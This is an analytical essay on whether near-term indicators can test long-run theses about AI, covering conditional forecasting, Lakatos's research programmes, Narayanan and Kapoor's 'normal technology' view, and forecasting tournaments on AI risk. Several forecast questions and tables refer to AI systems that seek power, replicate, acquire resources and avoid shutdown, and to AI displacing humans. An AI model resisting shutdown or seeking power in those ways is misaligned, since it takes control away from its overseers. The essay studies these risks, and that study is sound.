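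| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down a costly AI system that sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think a pathogen able to threaten extinction is feasible and cheap | Interviews | 1.37% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of controlling superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
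| A language model beats a top grandmaster at chess by 2028 | Platforms | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated in full scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because people on the platforms choose questions that interest them for their own sake. Few of those who voted on a question about robots playing football, for example, were thinking about extinction.

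Most of the score for the question about people being shut out came from one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The event therefore accounted for half of this forecaster's total extinction risk (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005), and the question removed 25% of the uncertainty. A question about a rare event can be very informative about a thesis that is even less likely, though it reveals little about one with a 60% probability. Without this forecaster, the question's average would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the interview questions due by 2030 would be roughly six times as informative as the platform ones. The interview questions would still have the advantage, but it rests on the opinions of seven or eight people.

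Eleven experts rated random subsets of the questions. On average, they put the probability of extinction at 17%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. The question they rated most informative was whether a general-purpose AI that reliably does what its developers intend would exist by 2070. News that a deadly pathogen had become feasible would move the two groups in opposite directions, raising the superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI and slightly lowering the experts'.

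A reader of a Forecasting Research Institute summary also raised the question of direction, asking why the experts thought a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable AI incident, would raise the risk when it might push governments to act. The Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in a separate project, which paired people worried about AI with sceptics, the worried group expected deadly warning shots to *lower* the risk. Mutual information is the same whichever way belief moves, so an entry should also state the direction to prevent its holder from citing the same disaster for either conclusion.

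### What prices show about a question's value

All these scores depend on people guessing how their own beliefs would change. Dai and colleagues measured actual changes, using the betting site Polymarket, where a contract's price serves as a probability. For each of 293 markets, eight language models each wrote one question that would be resolved within a 30-day window. The researchers compared the market's average price in the day before the answer became known with the average in the day after.

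The best of the eight, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per question, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random from the same window and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Scores rose with general ability, so the stronger models released since may do better. No one could reach the hindsight figure, because some large price moves are noise or complete surprises. Still, finding a question that will move belief is evidently much harder than writing one that sounds relevant.

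Small differences in wording mattered a lot. Traders in one market bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another's was whether they would arrest *and charge* one. When the police arrested two people on 25 October, the price moved by 0.135 bits. The charges four days later moved it by only 0.002, because traders had already taken in the news. Similarly, a planner would learn little from a Census reading in 2028 if payment records had already shown the rise in retail. The probabilities in an entry are valid only given what its holder knows on the day of writing.

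### Indicators that share a cause

Most planners will follow several indicators, but they should multiply the likelihood ratios only if the indicators are independent of one another, both when the thesis is true and when it is false. Suppose the holder of the slow-adoption thesis adds an entry for restaurants and hotels, with a threshold that again has a 0.1 probability of being crossed if the thesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. If both sectors cross their thresholds, multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which would cut belief in the thesis from 60% to about 6%.

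That is correct only if the two results are independent once we know whether the thesis is true. But shops and restaurants buy some of their till and stock software from the same suppliers. If those suppliers switch on AI features by default, both sectors may cross together even though few firms have changed how they work. Suppose that once one sector has crossed, the other has an 80% chance of crossing too, whether or not the thesis is true. The probability of seeing both cross is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if the thesis is true and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is still 0.2, so belief in the thesis falls to 23%, the same as after one crossing.

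McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking about combinations of indicators. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the sixteen possible combinations of results for four indicators, and the probability of extinction in each case. If all four warning signs appeared, their estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times what it was at the start. Taken separately, the same four indicators had average multipliers of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying these together gives over 1,400, which would raise the group's original estimate of 0.25% to more than 350%, an impossible probability.

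Shared causes explain only part of that gap. One or two extreme answers had inflated the largest multipliers, and the team averaged the answers differently in the two surveys. Oddly, all four disasters together also raised the risk estimate less than one of them did alone. By the time of the combinations survey, two of the seven participants had raised their overall estimate about fourfold, perhaps because of events in the meantime or because thinking through the scenarios changed their minds.

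Asking about every combination of indicators soon becomes impractical, since ten indicators have 1,024 combinations. A planner can instead take the indicators one at a time and ask how likely the next one is if the thesis is true, given everything already seen. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on drawing out experts' reasoning, adds that two questions may be redundant to one person and separately important to another. Someone who thinks software suppliers decide everything will treat shops and restaurants as one indicator, while someone who thinks managers decide will treat them as two. The holder should write down which view the entries assume.

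### Invented numbers, and how to score them

Nobody measured the 0.1 and the 0.5. Someone who holds the thesis and doesn't want to change course can write 0.45 and 0.5 instead, and the thesis's probability will then fall only from 60% to 57% when retail reaches 40%. The calculation looks rigorous, but it protects the thesis about as well as a rescue would.

The conditional-trees data make this objection stronger. The superforecasters rated most of the questions twice, about two months apart. For questions due by 2030, the correlation between a person's quick scores and later scores was only 0.03. The question about deep-learning revenue got zero from everyone in the quick round but ranked second in the longer one. The quick round allowed only a minute per question, and the wording of a few questions changed between rounds, but a planner could hardly commit money based on scores that change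 so much. Scores for the later dates were far more stable. Critics of forecasting also doubt that a number is the right thing to record. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final figures. Adding a sentence of reasoning beside each probability would address that point with little extra work.

Forecasters reply that a probability recorded beforehand can be scored. The usual method is the Brier score, which adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. In an example from Tetlock's slides, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.50 either way.

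The score discourages padding. The original retail entry implies a 26% chance that retail reaches 40%, and the version with the excuse implies 44%. Someone who believes 26% but writes 44% should expect a worse score, about 0.45 instead of 0.38. One entry proves nothing, but the penalty for padding adds up over dozens of them.

A holder could get round this by writing 0.26 for both probabilities. The implied forecast would still be 26%, with the same score, but no result could change the holder's belief in the thesis. To catch this, someone has to score that belief as well. After retail reaches 40%, a holder who followed the original entry gives the thesis a 23% chance, while the evasive holder still gives it 60%. If the thesis proves false, the first holder scores about 0.11 and the evasive one about 0.72. If it proves true, they score about 1.19 and 0.32, so the evasive holder will sometimes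 win. Over many theses, the evasive holder will do worse if the indicators were informative. Scoring belief in a thesis requires a rule for resolving it, which "adoption will stay slow" does not yet have.

Recorded probabilities also let us check whether people revise their estimates as far as they should. In a project that ran for almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to put probabilities on political and economic events. As Collins recounts in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones. When events surprised them, foxes moved about 59% as far as Bayes's rule required, and hedgehogs 19%. For the retail entry, a fox would stop at 38% and a hedgehog at 53%, instead of reaching 23%. In some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. Many experts also remembered their forecasts as better than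 they were, which a written record prevents.

Forecasters who record a figure in advance can still make excuses, but they then have to explain away a number they chose themselves. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how experts defended themselves when their conditional forecasts failed.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) paired the question about extinction by 2100 with four of the most informative indicators and invited the public to forecast them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants again once the 2030 questions are settled, to see whether they have changed their forecasts as they said they would. That would not show whether the changes were the right size, because nobody can score a probability for 2100 in 2030. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that even on questions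 five years ahead it is very hard to do appreciably better than chance.

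## The objection: near-term events cannot refute a thesis about decades

If experts hardly beat chance on questions five years ahead, a planner may wonder what anyone could learn from a two-year indicator about a change that takes thirty years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, made the best-known version of this objection about AI. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades. They think most AI news in any given year has little bearing on whether they are right.

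### From a better model to a changed economy

The thesis describes a chain of causes. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms decide to use the products, and use spreads as habits, job descriptions and sometimes laws change. Each step can only happen so fast. Driverless cars, for example, improved through a loop in which better software allowed more driving, which produced data for better software. A chess program can run such a loop in hours, but the cars took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

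Factories were slow to benefit from electricity too. The essay cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened. Owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines.

On this account, evidence about the first step is weak evidence about the last. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, noticed a surge of interest in their earlier essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people that August. They warned that these new sympathisers might have misunderstood the essay. They expect slow effects even if models keep improving fast, so neither a weak model nor "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" should change whether people agree with them. In Bayesian terms, each event is about as likely if they are right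 as if they are wrong.

Long timescales also make it hard to confirm early the thesis that change will be slow, though a sudden change can do a lot to refute it. Suppose someone gives the slow thesis a 60% chance and asks whether AI will visibly raise national productivity within two years. They might put the chance of "no" at 95% if the thesis is true and 85% if it is false, since even a fast transformation could start later than that. Seeing no effect would then raise their confidence in the thesis only to 63%, but a jump in productivity within two years would lower it to 33%.

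Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to describe the future year by year. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its team has often asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like. They answer that it will look much like 2025, and they offer no scenario for 2035 or 2045. Their reason is that a technology's social effects depend on how people respond to it, which is hard to guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI 2027 team, published a forecast in 2021 that was remarkably accurate about the technology, but he conceded that most of its predictions about society did not get even the direction right.

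"AI as Normal Technology" favors measuring how AI is used now. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, under 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. For policy, the paper recommends resilience, which means preparing to limit harms that nobody predicted.

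### Lakatos on when to hold on

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave a general argument for this kind of patience in a 1970 essay on research programmes. Duhem had pointed out that a failed prediction does not identify the faulty assumption. Lakatos added that scientists usually decide beforehand which assumptions to protect. A programme has a hard core, which its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the core was the laws of motion and gravitation, and the belt included assumptions about how the atmosphere bends starlight.

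One of Lakatos's cases lasted about a century. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at about 35.5, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. Their explanation was wrong, but chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which chemists of the time could not separate. Dropping Prout's hypothesis at the first bad measurement therefore meant losing an idea that was close to the truth.

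Lakatos distinguished honest revision from evasion by what each change to the protective belt adds. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its changes only explain away what has already happened. Confirming a progressive programme's predictions may take a long time. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did, sixteen years after his death.

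Lakatos also thought that people could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, because it might recover, as long as they did not deny its poor record. His standard helps planners judge a series of revisions, but it gives no date for abandoning a thesis, and a foundation that has to commit its money in 2027 needs one.

The hard core of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is the claim that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, in organisations, laws and people's habits. The guide says the core is this causal account, "not any of the specific impacts". Their predictions about particular abilities belong to the protective belt.

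### What the thesis rules out

Narayanan and Kapoor have named several events that would count against their view. The most sweeping appears in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI 2027 team from November 2025. It says the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. Strong AGI means systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning and adapting, but faster and more cheaply. No such system exists yet, and the decade ends in late 2035. The result may be hard to judge, because Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that we won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even after the fact.

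The 2025 essay's prediction about forecasting is much closer to being resolved. It predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It argues that these events involve a lot of unavoidable randomness, and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurately they can be predicted.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

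The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on the Institute's own benchmark. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects that the human scores in that comparison date from 2024. At least one sceptic, the forecaster de Neufville, now thinks that AI is close to the best humans (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), having written a year earlier that it could not compete with them.

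Some people believe AI already forecasts better than humans. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met a founder who said an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. This is weak evidence, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it. Some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 entrants had reliably beaten it.

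So the prediction has survived, and the authors should expect a tie. If human teams are near the limit of accuracy, the bots should catch up and then level off, but if much more accuracy is possible, the bots should overtake them. The next few seasons on Metaculus could show which is true, so they are a good near-term test of one part of a thesis about decades.

The wording needs tightening first. The essay allows the human team "simple automated tools", and the guide adds that advances in AI can improve human forecasters too. But a team that can copy the best bot's answers will hardly ever lose to it. A better entry would bar the human team from using AI forecasters and count only geopolitical questions. It would also define "meaningfully", perhaps as a statistically significant lead for the bots in two consecutive seasons before the end of 2027.

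Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, treats both predictions as false or soon to be false. Good evidence about persuasion is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that earlier experiments asked people only whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. A stricter experiment would require persuading people to do something that really hurt them, and no ethics board would approve it. Fraud cases may provide evidence, but they rarely include a comparison with a skilled human persuader. The prediction is unsettled in late 2026 and could stay that way for years.

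The test with the nearest deadline comes from *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that 2025 or 2026 brought a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan replied that this would be "a big shift" and would "significantly change my evaluation", because half a dozen barriers, including cost and poor reliability, would have fallen within a year or two. He was promising to reconsider his view, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing that it would be refuted.

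Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and Narayanan's own measurements suggest that no assistant has passed. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A reliable agent succeeds at the same task every time, copes with small changes, knows when it has failed and avoids irreversible mistakes. An assistant that fails unpredictably on 5% of errands has a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and running without supervision.

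This evidence comes from the person whose thesis is being tested, and the test depends on what that person would want to use. A fixed list of errands and an outside judge would have made the result much more convincing.

Narayanan accepted other tests in the same conversation. He said a reliable agent that was too slow and expensive to sell would be "super convincing". Training on games that carried over to open-ended tasks would also count against the thesis, as would evidence that AI companies were letting AI systems lead teams and move large sums of money. Any of these could happen within a year or two. The authors therefore discount news about what models can do, but accept early evidence that the barriers between models and the economy are weakening. This position is narrower than the claim that near-term events cannot refute a thesis about decades.

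### A breakthrough that should not matter

The hardest case for that distinction came on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called proving the hypothesis the challenge "most often named in advance as a warning sign" of dangerously advanced AI. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

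A proof in pure mathematics removes none of the barriers to using AI in a hospital or a shop, so on Narayanan and Kapoor's account it should hardly matter. But Yudkowsky was worried that methods which work on anything testable might also work on improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). So anything that makes self-improvement more likely should lower belief in their thesis at once, unless it also supports the thesis in some other way.

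Suppose someone gives the thesis a 50% chance of being true if self-improvement arrives and a 90% chance if it does not. If they think self-improvement has a 20% chance of arriving, their overall confidence in the thesis is 82%. If the Riemann proof makes them raise that 20% to 40%, their confidence falls to 74%. The proof should therefore lower their confidence a little, even if they accept the whole causal account.

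The authors have been paying more attention to self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that it was not a crux for them and that the AI community was nowhere close to it. In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He said that self-improvement was achievable in the lab but would not immediately put people out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) launched a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement.

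By Lakatos's standard, this revision looks progressive so far, because it came with a prediction that could fail. The prediction is that AI will do much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, including open-ended AI research. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem from a paper that is written but not yet public. The paper's researchers can then judge the agents' work, and the agents can't find the answer online. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the first papers the agents produced. They will repeat the test as models improve.

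The Riemann proof already makes the distinction somewhat harder to defend. In July, Narayanan suggested that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields behind great discoveries, though he stressed that this was a hypothesis. The authors can reply that they expected fast progress on tasks whose results a computer can check, which include mathematical proofs. But a proof that eluded mathematicians from 1859 until now is hard to call uncreative just because a computer can check it. If the authors reclassify every creative success as "checkable" after AI achieves it, the distinction will serve only to protect their thesis from refutation. They could guard against this by listing now the open-ended tasks they expect AI still to fail in 2028.

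### A weak claim and strong advice

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers and that it is "a very weak claim". In its barest form, the thesis is that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That would be just as true of a technology that spread through the economy in a month, so a government can't use it to judge whether to expect years of warning or weeks.

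Their policy advice depends on stronger claims. The essay sorts resilience measures into four groups. Three, which include research funding, incident reporting and support for a free press, should help whatever AI becomes, so a government can adopt them without accepting the thesis. The fourth includes open-weight releases and more competition between developers. The essay acknowledges that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommends pursuing them cautiously. It also opposes limits on who can have powerful AI, such as export controls and licences for developers.

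Those recommendations make sense only if AI will spread slowly and people can control it without first working out how to give it the right values. Both claims could be false, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI 2027 team, disputes them. So the thesis can guide policy, but only if it is stated so that evidence could count against it.

The authors also advise governments to be better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes, which requires some way to notice the change. In 2025 they proposed developing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), their project for comparing AI agents on benchmarks, into an early-warning system that identifies when agents cross the capability thresholds for transformative effects in a given field. They consider crossing a threshold necessary for such effects but not always sufficient.

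The table sets HAL and the authors' other tests against the parts of a testable entry.

| Test | Threshold | Deadline | Judge or data source | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI, built and deployed | Does virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper | Late 2035 | None named | Treat the view as failed or no longer useful |
| Geopolitical forecasting | "Meaningfully" better than trained humans | None | None named | None |
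| Persuasion against self-interest | "Meaningfully" better than trained humans | None | None named | None |
| Personal assistant | Good enough that Narayanan would want to use it | End of 2026 | Narayanan | Significantly change evaluation |
| HAL early warning | To be set for each field | None | HAL | None, though crossing one would "more acutely stress" the thesis |

Only the personal-assistant test has an entry in every column. HAL would be its data source, which most of the other tests lack. But crossing the threshold would not by itself count against the thesis, because the authors expect capabilities to keep rising. The test also needs to state how quickly economic effects would have to follow to count against the thesis.

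Adding that part would also largely answer the objection about decades, because the prediction period could start when the capability arrives. Suppose HAL results show that agents can handle ordinary insurance claims as reliably as experienced staff. A testable prediction would be that people will still decide more than half of such claims three years later. If people decided fewer than half, the barriers in that industry would have fallen in years rather than decades, whether the capability had arrived in 2027 or 2040. If people still decided most of them, the thesis would have passed a test that believers in rapid diffusion expected it to fail.

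Narayanan would leave more to judgement. Narayanan told Cotra that the claim about speed limits was too imprecise for a yes-or-no forecasting question, but that people could still test it by collecting many indicators and judging which worldview fits them best. But in the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that as more data on the speed of AI adoption comes out, each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the insurance threshold before anyone knew the result.

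## Do near-term observations separate rival long-run theses about AI?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two camps that disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The camps tried to agree in advance on what evidence should change their views, as the insurance test would require. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this method an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

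Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters who had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The other eleven were worried about AI, and included safety researchers recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

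They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and four that took about an hour. As in the Institute's conditional trees, participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened.

The two groups hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers were giving AI risk that spring, not to anything the sceptics had said.

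### What the best question would achieve

The question with the most potential to narrow the disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect on the disagreement within every pairing of a sceptic with a worried participant. In the median pair, "Blake" put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and "Yael" at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

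- If evaluators find these abilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. The gap grows to about 30 points.
- If they do not, Blake goes to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%. The gap shrinks to about 19 points.

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. They report an expected gap of 21.5 points, 1.2 points smaller than before. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points instead, apparently because the published figure applies a percentage calculated on a logarithmic scale. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

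The alarming result is that the abilities appear, which would push this pair further apart. They converge only if the abilities fail to appear, and nobody can be sure of that until the end of 2030. A planner could therefore get an early signal only if the dispute widens.

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the answers in a row do not average exactly to the group's starting belief.

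| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event | Their risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Their risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
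| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

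The most informative question for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That is reasonable, since those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but the question doesn't specify what that evidence would be. The two lists of top questions otherwise had nothing in common. The worried group's questions were about war between major powers and progress in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power or swing elections on their own. Economic growth is often raised in public arguments about AI, but questions about it had no informational value for the median member of either group.

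Part of the reason is arithmetic, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, or the estimate would already be higher. But the groups also agreed about much of what lies ahead. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Because both groups expect these capabilities to arrive, measuring them does little to separate the two views. The worried group also gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. They disagreed about timing, with the median worried participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450.

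Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary objected that this is a general difference in worldview only if the worried group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Otherwise, the group might be making an unjustified exception for one idea.

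People may not update their views as they said they would. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. The worried group's median risk estimate after such disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. Many of the same people had not expected new policies to change their views much, but policy news changed the views of several of them during the project. The 1.2-point figure is therefore a rough guide to how much they will learn from the question.

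If the events themselves don't settle the matter, track records might still show whose long-run judgment to trust, but so far neither camp's near-term record is a reason to believe it about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and people's accuracy had no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. With so few resolved questions, only some of them about AI, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation.

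### Four models of automated AI research

Much of the argument between the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor depends on whether AI will take over AI research, which is a nearer-term question than catastrophe by 2100. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on the question for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind.

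| Model | How automation proceeds | What should eventually set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the research, and each gain speeds up the next, from a 20% boost to tenfold and far beyond | Progress keeps accelerating and human involvement falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share, but research yields too little to keep the gains compounding | The automated share rises while capabilities level off |
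| Amdahl's law | Some tasks, such as devising new research programmes, resist automation and hold back the rest | Human effort concentrates in the same few tasks |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Researchers' tasks keep changing, even if progress is fast |

Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, a job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f) if a share f of it becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. Automating 80% of AI research would therefore make it five times as fast, and automating 95% would make it twenty times as fast. Skeptics and believers in an explosion can both accept this formula, but believers expect f to keep rising. When AI does 80% of the work, the two sides may agree about everything that has happened so far and disagree only about the last 20%.

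Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the argument, because each side's assumptions let it explain contrary evidence as temporary. Suppose AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress takes this as a sign that their general intelligence is limited, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer. Or suppose AI automates more and more research tasks. Someone who expects fast progress thinks this will speed up the automation of the remaining tasks. Someone who expects slow progress replies that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will sooner reach the tasks that stall it.

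These replies are attempts to rescue a thesis from contrary evidence, but they can be useful if they lead to predictions. Someone who blames the software, for example, should say how soon the models will match people at ordinary computer work once the software improves.

The participants still thought indicators were worth collecting. They favoured measures of three broad abilities: completing tasks that take people a long time, handling "messy" tasks without clear instructions or success criteria, and learning new skills on the job. They also proposed tests at successive levels, from engineering through experiments and ideas to research strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for the top two levels, and warned that evidence from those levels might arrive only shortly before full automation. How quickly AI moves from one level to the next could give earlier notice.

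Other indicators would come from inside AI companies, such as the size of the tasks staff hand over to AI, the pace of improvement in training methods, and the gap between the best internal model and the best public one. Outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to disclose. The list has no thresholds or deadlines, so a government can use it to decide what to watch but not which readings should change its mind.

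### The disagreements two rival teams failed to find

Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team, Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended the workshop. Over the two days they looked for "near-term strongly-held points of disagreement" and were surprised to find none. The joint statement in Asterisk that November followed from this failed search. Besides the conditions under which Narayanan and Kapoor would give up their view, it contains several forecasts that both teams shared.

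The teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They said the same of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, including its third version. When that version came out in March 2026, people could solve all of it and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The forecast looks good, but slow progress would not have refuted it, because the teams had only called the result "possible". Likewise, they said none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to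 Paris at the end of 2029, and an AI that could do so by then would not refute that remark.

They made a riskier prediction about early 2029, that the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI systems unable to "independently discover new science". The jobs prediction has held up so far. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

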